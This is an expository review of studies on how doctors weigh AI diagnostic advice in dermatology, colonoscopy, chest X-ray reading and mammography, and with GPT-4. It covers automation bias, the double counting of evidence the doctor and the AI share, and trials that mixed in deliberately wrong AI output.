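The adoption rates are better evidence about selectivity. Experts switched to the AI's answer in 16 of the 57 disagreements where it was right and 5 of the 18 where it was wrong, or 28% in both cases. Non-experts switched in 38% of disagreements where the AI was right and 29% where it was wrong. The experts' resistance looks almost perfectly indiscriminate, but four experts and 18 disagreements where the AI was wrong are too few to establish that. The non-experts' slightly greater selectivity could easily be chance.

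In interviews afterwards, endoscopists often could not give a specific reason for disregarding the AI, except that it "did not feel right". They could have used the steadiness of the heat map as a clue, since it sometimes stayed on the screen and sometimes flickered on and off over the same spot. The heat map was steady for 82% of the changes from a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but for only 37.5% of the changes from right to wrong.

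### Skill, training and the colonoscopy data

Experts differ from beginners in seniority, habit and confidence as well as skill. To look at skill alone, Berger and colleagues took the five studies where the same people judged the same cases with and without AI, divided participants into thirds by unaided accuracy, and estimated d′ and c for each third. Neither measure differed systematically between high and low performers.

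This is more surprising for c than for d′. People who are often wrong have more to gain from an accurate AI and should accept more of its advice, but the low performers didn't. Berger and colleagues conclude that people do not use AI advice adaptively when they receive it directly. The test is crude, though. In one of the dermatology datasets each doctor judged only 24 images, so luck partly determined who was in the top third, and the top third of a lay sample judging deepfakes are not experts in the usual sense.

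In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) asked 10 expert and 11 non-expert endoscopists to decide from 504 colonoscopy videos whether a growth in the bowel was an adenoma, the type that can turn into cancer. The endoscopists diagnosed each batch of videos unaided, then saw it again at least two weeks later with the AI's diagnosis on the screen.

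The researchers measured how the odds of a correct diagnosis changed between the sessions. When the AI was right, the experts' odds rose by a factor of 3.2 and the non-experts' by 3.7. When it was wrong, the experts' odds fell by a factor of 2.2 and the non-experts' by 1.6. Both groups gained more from correct advice than they lost to wrong advice, so both were selective to some degree. The experts were less selective, mainly because wrong advice lowered their odds more.

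Reverberi and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the experts were guarding against missed adenomas. The experts accepted the AI's mistaken "adenoma" diagnoses more readily than non-experts, and with its help they caught more adenomas but got no better at recognizing harmless growths. Missing an adenoma is usually the worse mistake, so their caution may be good medical practice even though it counts as poor discrimination.

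The study also suggests that the endoscopists used the AI's apparent confidence to decide when to accept its advice. The AI's label could change from frame to frame or vanish for a while, and the endoscopists rated how confident it seemed. When they had disagreed with the AI in the first session, they switched to its diagnosis in 89% of cases if it seemed very confident and in 28% if it seemed very unconfident. The AI was right 91% of the time when it seemed very confident and 67% when it seemed very unconfident, so these impressions were informative. However, the endoscopists gave the ratings in the same session as their final diagnosis, so some may have rated the AI as unconfident because they had already decided it was wrong.

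### Revising an answer or reading afresh

The specialists in these studies varied widely in how often they took the AI's advice. The dermatologists switched to the AI's diagnosis in 11% of the cases where either they or the AI was right, but not both. The colonoscopists switched in 69% of all disagreements, and the ear specialists in 79%.

The tasks the researchers set may be part of the explanation. The dermatologists had just marked their answer on a slider, could still see it, and had to decide at once whether they had been wrong. The colonoscopists and ear specialists came back after weeks or months and made a new diagnosis with the AI's answer in front of them. Few of them probably remembered what they had said about a particular image, so they could accept the advice without having to retract anything. If so, much of the dermatologists' resistance was reluctance to change an answer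 they had just given, and doctors who see the AI's reading from the start might resist less.

The same difference in design may make the ear and colonoscopy specialists look more selective than they were, because any errors they would have corrected on a second reading without AI are counted as good advice taken. Neither study had a group that read the images twice without AI, so the number of these corrections is unknown. The dermatologists revised their diagnoses immediately, which largely avoids this problem, and they showed the least sign of selectivity.

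## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI probabilities

In an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, most never saw the same patient twice, which largely avoids the problem of repeat readings. The radiologists and the AI gave probabilities instead of a single diagnosis, which makes it possible to estimate how much the AI's evidence changed a radiologist's probabilities and how much it should have.

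In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) showed the radiologists chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. Some X-rays came with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), some with both and some with neither. For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to estimate the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

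The researchers ran three versions of the experiment. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 60 patients once, 15 in each of four conditions. In the second, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group each read X-rays from 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists each read X-rays from 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

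The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier published in 2019 and trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. The radiologists knew it used only the image. Before starting, they read about its accuracy and saw its predictions for 50 example patients.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used specialists' judgment as the standard. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years of experience, read the X-rays and histories of all 324 patients. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a problem with the heart or the centre of the chest). By the specialists' standard, about 15% of the readings for these two findings were positive.

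### Moving towards the AI without improving

The AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning that 85% of the time it gave a random patient with a finding a higher probability than a random patient without it. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's unaided answer with the AI's prediction had an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' answers contained information that the AI's predictions lacked.

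The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account. Without the predictions, their probabilities differed from the AI's by 21 percentage points on average, and seeing the predictions closed nearly a fifth of that gap. But their average distance from the specialists' verdict stayed at about 23 points, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced it by 4%.

Open distrust doesn't explain the result, since only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain it either. Radiologists who could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy were no more accurate than the others, though they seem to have moved further towards the AI, which could be chance.

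The average effect combines gains and losses of similar size. When the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, seeing the prediction brought radiologists' assessments closer to the specialists'. Seeing uncertain predictions, in the middle of the scale, made their assessments worse. Too few predictions were above 80% to say much about the effect of confident positive predictions.

The AI's predictions helped radiologists who had been uncertain without them and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This pattern is weaker evidence, because some of it would probably appear without any AI. A radiologist who says 3% on one reading will often say something higher on the next, and since most such patients are healthy, the second answer will look worse. A radiologist who says 50% will more often give a lower number the next time, which looks like an improvement. Grouping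 cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, because the prediction doesn't change between readings.

### Adding up two sources of evidence

More information should never make an ideal reasoner worse on average, so the radiologists must have combined the AI's evidence with their own incorrectly. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues used a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980.

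It works with odds. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, says to multiply the odds by the strength of the new evidence, meaning how many times likelier that evidence is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Evidence of strength 6 turns odds of 0.25 into 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and Grether's formula then gives each part a weight:

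log odds after seeing the AI = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

A radiologist who perfectly combines the AI's evidence with their own has b = 1 and d = 1. Agarwal and colleagues define automation neglect as b smaller than d, meaning the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own. If b is larger than d, the radiologist shows automation bias.

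The formula doesn't specify how to measure the strength of the AI's evidence. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist's opinion may already reflect much of what the AI detects. An ideal reasoner counts only what the AI adds. Someone who overlooks the overlap treats the AI's evidence as independent and counts the shared part twice. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect.

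### Why only double counting explains the harm

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of an opacity at 30%, and the AI then says 50%. About 15% of patients have an opacity, so a well-calibrated prediction of 50% multiplies the usual odds by about 5.7. If the radiologist gives this evidence a weight of 0.26 and keeps full weight on their own opinion, the radiologist's odds rise by a factor of 5.7^0.26, or about 1.6, and the probability goes from 30% to 40%.

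Whether that is an improvement depends on what the AI saw.

| | The AI saw something new | The AI saw only what the radiologist saw |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist before seeing the AI | 30% | 30% |
| Radiologist after seeing the AI | 40% | 40% |
| Ideal reasoner after seeing the AI | 71% | 30% |

The median radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding, which implies recommending follow-up whenever the probability exceeds one third. Moving from 30% to 40% would therefore lead this radiologist to recommend follow-up. That change is right if the AI's evidence was new, because an ideal reasoner would also have crossed the one-third threshold, but wrong if the evidence was shared, in which case the radiologist would have decided better without the AI.

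Underweighting alone can never do this kind of harm. A radiologist who measures the AI's evidence correctly but gives it too little weight moves in the right direction and stops short. If they move from 30% to 40% when an ideal reasoner would move to 71%, any decision they change is one the ideal reasoner would change too. With a threshold of 50%, they would fail to change a decision they should have changed, but would do no worse than without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for every threshold and every strength of evidence, provided that d is exactly 1.

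Double counting can even move a radiologist's probability in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a cloudy patch, and the AI usually predicts 70% when a patch that obvious is a real opacity. A prediction of 40% should then make the radiologist less worried. But 40% is far above the 15% base rate, so radiologists who treat the prediction as independent of what they saw become more worried. In the data, seeing an AI prediction between 20% and 60% raised radiologists' probabilities on average, whereas an ideal reasoner's would have fallen.

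Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of readings, the AI's evidence should have moved the radiologist in the opposite direction from the one it appeared to support. Seeing the AI in those readings increased the radiologist's distance from the specialists' verdict by 4.2 points. In another 25.1%, the evidence pointed the right way and was at least as strong as it seemed, and the distance fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, the evidence pointed the right way but was weaker than it seemed, and the distance rose by 3.2 points. Weighted by their shares of readings, these changes almost cancel out, which explains how an accurate AI could change so many opinions without changing their average quality.

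### The estimated weights

In the best-fitting version of the model, b = 0.26, d = 0.88, and radiologists ignore the overlap. They therefore treated AI evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by ten as if it multiplied them by only 1.8. Because d is slightly below 1, they also moved their own confident answers slightly toward 50% before taking the AI's evidence into account. Their own odds of ten to one counted as 7.6 to one, and a probability of 5% counted as 7%.

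These estimates come from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without AI. Agarwal and colleagues compared the selected model with two others in which radiologists allow for the overlap. On their measure of misfit, where lower is better, the selected model scored 3.3 and the others scored 32 and 29. It also correctly predicts the direction of the gains and losses, but predicts much smaller ones than the researchers observed. Chance variation between readings may explain part of this gap, because the researchers classified readings by the radiologists' unaided answers.

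Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of liability might lead radiologists to raise their probabilities after an AI warning but never lower them after reassurance. On average, the radiologists did lower their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than the evidence for double counting. The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 are based on the radiologists' unaided probabilities as stated, but people who say 5% may be right less often than that implies. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the unaided answers for such errors before estimating the weights, b rose from 0.26 to 0.60 and d fell from 0.88 to 0.64. With this correction, radiologists appear to discount both sources by about the same amount, and very little automation neglect remains. The model with double counting still fitted far better than the others.

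The log-odds formula is also open to dispute. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) asked 377 lay people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, and then gave them an AI's verdict. People moved most when the verdict contradicted a confident opinion, whereas the formula implies that opinions near 0% or 100% should barely move. The formula captured 42% of the predictable variation in average responses. A simpler rule, in which people keep their opinion if the AI agrees and otherwise move a fixed fraction of the way towards 50%, captured 91%. Kovach and colleagues found suggestive signs of the same behaviour in the radiologists' data. However, when Agarwal and colleagues made their model more flexible, the point at which radiologists would switch decisions hardly changed. When Kovach and colleagues fitted the log-odds formula to their own participants,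 they too found automation neglect, with weights of 0.51 and 0.78.

### Discounting without discriminating

On this account, the radiologists' resistance was indiscriminate in one respect, because they discounted the AI's evidence by the same factor whether it was new to them or repeated what they already knew. The estimates can't show whether they discounted wrong predictions more heavily than right ones, because the model assumes a single weight b for all of the AI's advice.

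In this model, however, people can give the AI the same weight and still differ in whether they adopt its advice. Suppose two radiologists both give the AI a weight of 0.26 and see the same prediction of 50%. The one who starts at 30% ends at 40% and recommends follow-up, while the one who starts at 10% ends at 15% and doesn't. People tend to be less sure of themselves when they are wrong, so they will accept correct advice more often than wrong advice even if they give all advice the same weight. A modest gap between the two adoption rates, like the one in Berger and colleagues' pooled data, may therefore reflect people's knowledge of their own uncertainty rather than any ability to judge the AI.

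Yu and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence, from 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average probability, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, seeing it increased their error by about 17 points. Very roughly, they moved a fifth of the way towards these badly wrong predictions. They moved about the same proportion of the way towards the AI's predictions in general, so they don't seem to have filtered out even its largest errors. Only 371 readings involved errors that large, and these were the AI's own errors rather than ones planted by researchers.

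### Who gains from the AI

Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, a specialty in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists gained from the AI, whether taken separately or together. If experienced radiologists were better at judging the AI, they should have gained more from it. The result is compatible with the finding of Küper and colleagues that longer-serving dermatologists accepted less of both the right and the wrong advice, since the harm from rejecting right advice can offset the benefit of rejecting wrong advice.

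Radiologists' skill without AI did not reliably predict how much they gained from it either. Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on separate patients, and the strong relationship that appears when both are measured on the same patients disappeared. That relationship is misleading because a radiologist who has bad luck on some patients looks unskilled and then appears to improve once the luck evens out.

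Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, qualifies this result. He examined the calibration of all 227 radiologists, meaning how closely their average confidence matched their accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI than others with similar calibration, and better calibrated radiologists gained more than others with similar accuracy. The benefit of calibration makes sense if knowing when they are likely to be wrong helps radiologists decide when to listen to the AI.

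The differences are small, though. Average accuracy over the 15 findings rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI, and one standard deviation of calibration was associated with a difference of about half a percentage point. In a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match Yu and colleagues' group, Martin found associations in the same directions, but neither was statistically significant. An association between traits and gains also doesn't show that teaching radiologists to be better calibrated would help them use AI.

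### The radiologist or the AI, but seldom both

Agarwal and colleagues examine what the double counting means for how hospitals should use AI. For each X-ray, a hospital could let the AI decide, ask a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, or ask one who doesn't. The researchers worked out the best choice for each level of the AI's prediction, given how the radiologists behaved, a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time and a range of costs for a missed finding.

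For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Showing radiologists the prediction is rarely the best choice because it helps them mainly when the prediction is confident, and in those cases the AI does better alone. When the prediction is uncertain, radiologists do better than the AI, but seeing the prediction makes them worse. Radiologists who combined the evidence correctly would use the AI's predictions in many more cases.

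Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, used data from the experiment to test a method in which showing the AI's output is also a case-by-case choice. Across this and two other tasks, its policies did at least as well as the alternatives tested.

#### A different standard

The case for letting the AI decide depends on the AI being more accurate than most radiologists, and whether it is depends on who defines the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their comparisons using several other standards for the right answer, including the average opinion of the other participants.

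| Standard | Share of radiologists less accurate than the AI | Change in radiologists' error when they saw the AI (no clinical history) |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists, average above 50% | 78% | +0.3 points |
| Five specialists, average above 30% | 78% | −0.1 points |
| Five specialists, clear cases only | 61% | +0.7 points |
| Other participants, with clinical history | 43% | +0.8 points |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | +1.9 points |

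The AI's predictions brought no real improvement under any of the standards used to judge accuracy. Most of the changes in radiologists' accuracy were close to zero, with margins of error of a little under one point either way, and the largest was clearly harmful. The finding that the AI outperformed radiologists is much less certain. Judged by their peers' consensus, the typical radiologist was slightly better than the AI, and a radiologist who discounted its predictions had good reason to.

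Both standards are fallible. The specialists were better qualified, but there were only five of them. The participants' consensus averages about 16 opinions per case, but it may repeat mistakes they shared, which would make them look more accurate and the AI less accurate. The two standards agree on 89% of cases, so the AI's ranking depends on the remaining 11%, presumably the hardest ones. A CT scan or later diagnosis might settle some of those, but doctors order such tests mostly for patients they already suspect are ill.

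#### A newer AI

CheXpert was seven years old when Agarwal and colleagues issued the August 2026 version of their paper. A more accurate successor would presumably give fewer uncertain predictions, the kind that made radiologists' readings worse. Radiologists with the same habits might therefore benefit from seeing its predictions. But the AI would also be better on its own, so it doesn't follow that radiologists should see its predictions more often.

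Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out this trade-off mathematically for people who ignore shared evidence. The result depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has:

- If the overlap is small, AI help improves decisions from the start.
- If it is moderate, a weak AI makes people worse and a stronger one makes them better.
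- If it is large, AI help is never the best choice, and the right policy jumps from the person alone to the AI alone.

In all three cases the AI should eventually decide alone, unless people learn to use it better. A weak AI with moderate overlap could explain the radiologists' results, in which case the lack of benefit might be temporary. A large overlap could also explain them, in which case assisted radiologists would never be the best option, even if the AI improved. The experiment used only one AI, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

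Clinical history improved the radiologists' answers, and CheXpert could not use it, which is one reason to keep radiologists involved. An AI that also read the doctor's notes and laboratory results would reduce that advantage. It would also share more evidence with the radiologist, who could then count more of it twice. The conclusion that radiologists and AI should mostly work separately might therefore still hold for a newer system, but with the AI taking a larger share of the cases.

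The radiologists' habits may also change, since they were new to the tool. The hospital radiologists in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) rejected 30% of an AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year.

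## Clinicians shown AI reads that were deliberately wrong

When radiologists get used to an AI and accept more of its findings, their accuracy depends more on noticing the few that are wrong. A good AI makes few errors, so several research teams have tested clinicians by mixing deliberately wrong AI output with correct output. If resistance to AI advice protects experts against error, they should lose little accuracy when the advice is wrong.

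### Twelve wrong suggestions in fifty

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggested ratings they wrongly believed came from an AI. They used the BI-RADS scale, where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

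| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

Even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Experience helped most clearly when the suggested category was too high. In those cases, the inexperienced group scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, and the very experienced group scored 1.2.

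*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, credits the experiment with strong internal validity. That is fair as regards its main conclusion, that the suggestions swayed the radiologists. But the radiologists never rated the mammograms unaided, so the experiment can't show whether they were selective. If p is their unaided accuracy, and equally high on both sets of mammograms, then

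gap = (1 − p)H + pF

where H and F are, as before, the adoption rates for right and wrong advice. The gap is thus a weighted average of the two, and a large gap means only that people took a lot of advice.

If the very experienced group's unaided accuracy was 60%, they would have taken 56% of right advice and 24% of wrong advice, which is fairly selective. If it was 72%, they would have taken 37% of each. If it was 80%, they would have taken about 12% of right advice and 43% of wrong advice. If all three groups were indiscriminate, their unaided accuracies would have been 49%, 57% and 72%, from least to most experienced. That is a believable progression, so the results could have arisen without anyone telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

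### Categories shifted by one step

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart. They read them once alone, once with an AI's category, and once with the category plus a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the AI. Without telling them, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step. The radiologists saw the AI's category before making a decision in half of the altered cases and after an initial read in the other half.

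| Followed the altered category (no heatmap) | Two least experienced | Two in the middle | Two most experienced | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shown first | 41.7% | 36.7% | 30.0% | 36.1% |
| AI shown second | 38.3% | 35.0% | 28.3% | 33.9% |

The figures for the middle pair follow from the totals. The trend with experience matches the one in the earlier experiment, but it is weak evidence. In each row, the least and most experienced pairs differ by only six or seven readings out of 60, a difference that one unusually trusting radiologist could explain.

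Forming a reading before seeing the AI's gave surprisingly little protection. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises trainees to do this as the easiest available protection against anchoring on the AI's answer. In the experiment, reading first was associated with a rate only two points lower. The comparison overstates the benefit of reading first, because the second row counts only correct first reads that the radiologist then abandoned. If 86% of first reads were correct, as on the unaltered cases, the radiologists abandoned about 39% of those correct reads, compared with 15% for the dermatologists who worked with a slider.

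The unaltered cases give a rough estimate of how often the radiologists rejected correct advice. Their accuracy on these cases rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps. If the AI had been right every time, it could have corrected the remaining 13.8%, so the radiologists on balance accepted about 28% of the possible corrections and rejected 72%. The AI presumably made some mistakes, so fewer corrections were possible and the radiologists accepted a larger share of them. With heatmaps, they also abandoned about 20% of their correct first reads for an altered category. The 28% and 20% are close to the 34% and 20% that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets.

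The definition of wrong advice was also debatable. A shift from category 1 to 2 makes no difference to the patient, but a shift from 4 to 3 can cancel a biopsy. If the AI's original category was off by one, the alteration may also have corrected it.

Heatmaps seemed to help a lot. The radiologists who saw them followed 17.8% of altered categories when the AI came first and 17.2% when it came second, about half the earlier rates. The least experienced pair improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the AI came first. But the heatmaps came in the third reading of the same images, when the radiologists knew both the cases and the AI better. The effect was also smaller after statistical adjustment, with an odds ratio of 0.56, which would reduce a rate of 36% to 24% rather than 18%.

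The way the researchers created the errors may have made the heatmaps unusually useful. They changed the AI's category, and if they kept the original heatmap, a radiologist could see a bright patch over a suspicious mass next to a reassuring category. When a model really misjudges an image, its heatmap reflects the same misjudgement.

### Heatmaps that highlighted the bones

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations from flawed models. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They assessed some patients without AI and others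 with ratings from a reasonably accurate model or from models that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. One biased model, for example, gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps as explanations. For the age-biased model, these highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age rather than pneumonia.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the clinicians' accuracy in each condition:

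| | No heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | not applicable |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heatmaps as explanations reduced that loss by only 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The heatmaps may still have a small benefit, but they were not the safeguard regulators had hoped for.

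Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points and right advice raised it by only 2.9, but this comparison exaggerates how much more persuasive the wrong advice was, because clinicians who are right 73% of the time have 73 points to lose and 27 to gain. If the standard model had always been right and the biased ones always wrong, the clinicians would have accepted about 11% of the available corrections and given up about 15% of their right answers. With heatmaps, the figures would be 16% and 12%. The true rates were probably higher, because neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, but these results don't suggest more than slight selectivity.

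Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to convey. Many may not have known what to look for, since two thirds were unaware that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Most were also generalists, and a radiologist might have been less willing to accept a pneumonia diagnosis based on the spine.

### Why discounting advice does not filter it

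A clinician who gives AI advice too little weight can reject strong, correct advice and still follow weaker, mistaken advice. Suppose a radiologist orders a biopsy whenever cancer seems more likely than not (real thresholds are far lower), and gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, as in the chest X-ray experiment. On one mammogram, the radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 5%, and the AI correctly supplies evidence that should multiply the odds by 20. Given full weight, that evidence would raise the chance to 51%, but this radiologist raises it only to 10% and doesn't order a biopsy. On a second mammogram, the radiologist correctly leans towards cancer, at 55%, and the AI mistakenly supplies evidence that would divide the odds by five if given full weight. The radiologist drops to 45% and decides against a biopsy.

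Radiologists would notice if an AI called an obvious tumour benign, but a category that is one step off is easier to accept because it requires only a small change to their assessment and may match a doubt they already had. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found that the type and number of visible signs of cancer affected how readily radiologists dropped a positive assessment in response to mistaken AI advice.

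Anchoring can lead clinicians either to resist AI advice or to accept it. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes the usual form, in which a radiologist sticks with an initial diagnosis despite conflicting information. The dermatologists with sliders may have done this. If the AI's answer is on the screen from the start, it can become the anchor instead, and clinicians then stick with its mistakes out of the same habit that leads them to reject correct advice.

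It also matters whether the AI raises a false alarm or misses a cancer. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The errors were the AI's own, but the researchers had selected the cases to include many of them. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they caught) fell from 71% when reading alone to 39% with the AI. For healthy women whom the AI flagged, their specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%.

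An editorial quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) takes this to mean that experienced readers judged false alarms well but gave in to automation bias when the AI missed a cancer. This may be because a mark on the image gives readers a specific place to check, which they don't have when the AI marks nothing. A study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, fits this account. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans with false AI findings as unremarkable, the same number as without AI, while for inexperienced readers the number fell from 19 without AI to 7 with it.

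The British results may reflect a general reluctance to recall women in the second round rather than skill at spotting false alarms. That reluctance would also have led readers to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw such a shift overall, with sensitivity falling from 81% to 75% and specificity rising from 67% to 86% when readers used AI. The readers may also have been following the AI when they cleared women it had flagged, because it displayed any region that scored 10 or more out of 100, and a low score can reassure a reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with marks scored at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on it unaided, compared with two when they used the AI.

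Taib and colleagues suggest that readers searched less when the AI had not marked the cancer. Readers did move their eyes slightly less often on these cases (0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47), but such a small change seems unlikely to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity by itself.

Radiologists in a working screening programme, by contrast, dismissed most of what an AI flagged. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial of about 55,000 women, radiologists discussed every flagged mammogram before deciding whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Of the women recalled, 22% in the first group and 3.4% in the second had cancer. A flag from the AI alone therefore led to a recall a third as often as a flag from one radiologist, but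 it led to a cancer diagnosis about 1% of the time, which was twice as often.

This looks like under-reliance, but good selection would also produce a high cancer rate among the few women recalled. Only follow-up can distinguish the two, by showing how many of the other 95% had cancer.

### A trial in which AI support helped

AI is wrong far less often in ordinary screening than in these experiments, and the benefit of its correct advice can easily outweigh the harm from its errors. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5%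 in both groups. Somewhat fewer cancers surfaced between screenings with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it), though chance could explain that difference.

These results strongly support using the system, but they don't show how well the radiologists judged its advice. Besides giving advice, the AI assigned each mammogram to either one or two radiologists. Part of the benefit may have come from directing their attention to the riskiest examinations, which doesn't depend on their ability to spot the AI's mistakes.

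Even if all of the benefit had come from the AI's advice, radiologists could have responded to that advice in very different ways. Suppose the AI flags half of the cancers that radiologists would miss alone and fails to flag 5% of those they would find. Sensitivity would rise from 73.8% to 80.5% if they accepted 51% of the AI's correct flags and never dismissed a cancer because the AI hadn't flagged it. It would rise by the same amount if they accepted 71% of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, or if they accepted 79% of its correct flags and dismissed every cancer it failed to flag.

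## Physicians who did no better with GPT-4 than without it

The radiologists in the Swedish trial received the AI's output automatically, but a physician using a chatbot has to ask for advice, and the quality of that advice depends partly on the question. Physicians can therefore fail to benefit from an accurate AI for reasons other than rejecting its advice, which complicates the best-known evidence of such failures.

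*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of whether GPT-4, the model then behind OpenAI's paid chatbot, helped physicians diagnose. The trial ran in November and December 2023, when 29 of the 50 participants used such chatbots less than once a month or had hardly ever tried one.

The 50 physicians were recruited through email lists at Stanford, the University of Virginia and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Twenty-six were attendings (fully trained) and 24 were residents (still in specialist training), and 44 of the 50 worked in internal medicine. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only their usual resources. Everyone had an hour to work through up to six written cases.

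Each case gave a real patient's history, examination findings and laboratory results. The cases came from a 1994 study of diagnostic software and had never been published, so they weren't in GPT-4's training data. The researchers replaced some giveaway terms with plain descriptions, such as "purple, red, lacy rash" for "livedo reticularis".

For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing which group the physician belonged to. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. The physicians with GPT-4 took slightly less time per case, but chance could explain that.

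### What GPT-4 scored alone

The researchers also gave GPT-4 the six cases three times without a participating physician. Its median score was 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 points higher than the group with conventional resources. On these estimates, physicians with access to GPT-4 gained an eighth of what they could have gained by submitting its answers.

The 16-point estimate is rough because it is based on only 18 answers to six cases, and its 95% interval runs from 2 to 30 points. The physicians with GPT-4 would have gained all of its advantage if the true figure were 2 points, but almost none of it if the figure were 30.

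Goh and colleagues also wrote the prompt for the test of GPT-4 alone, refining it over several rounds according to established principles, and supplied the full text of each case. The physicians got no training in prompting. GPT-4 therefore scored 92% with an expert prompt, and the answers the physicians saw may have been worse.

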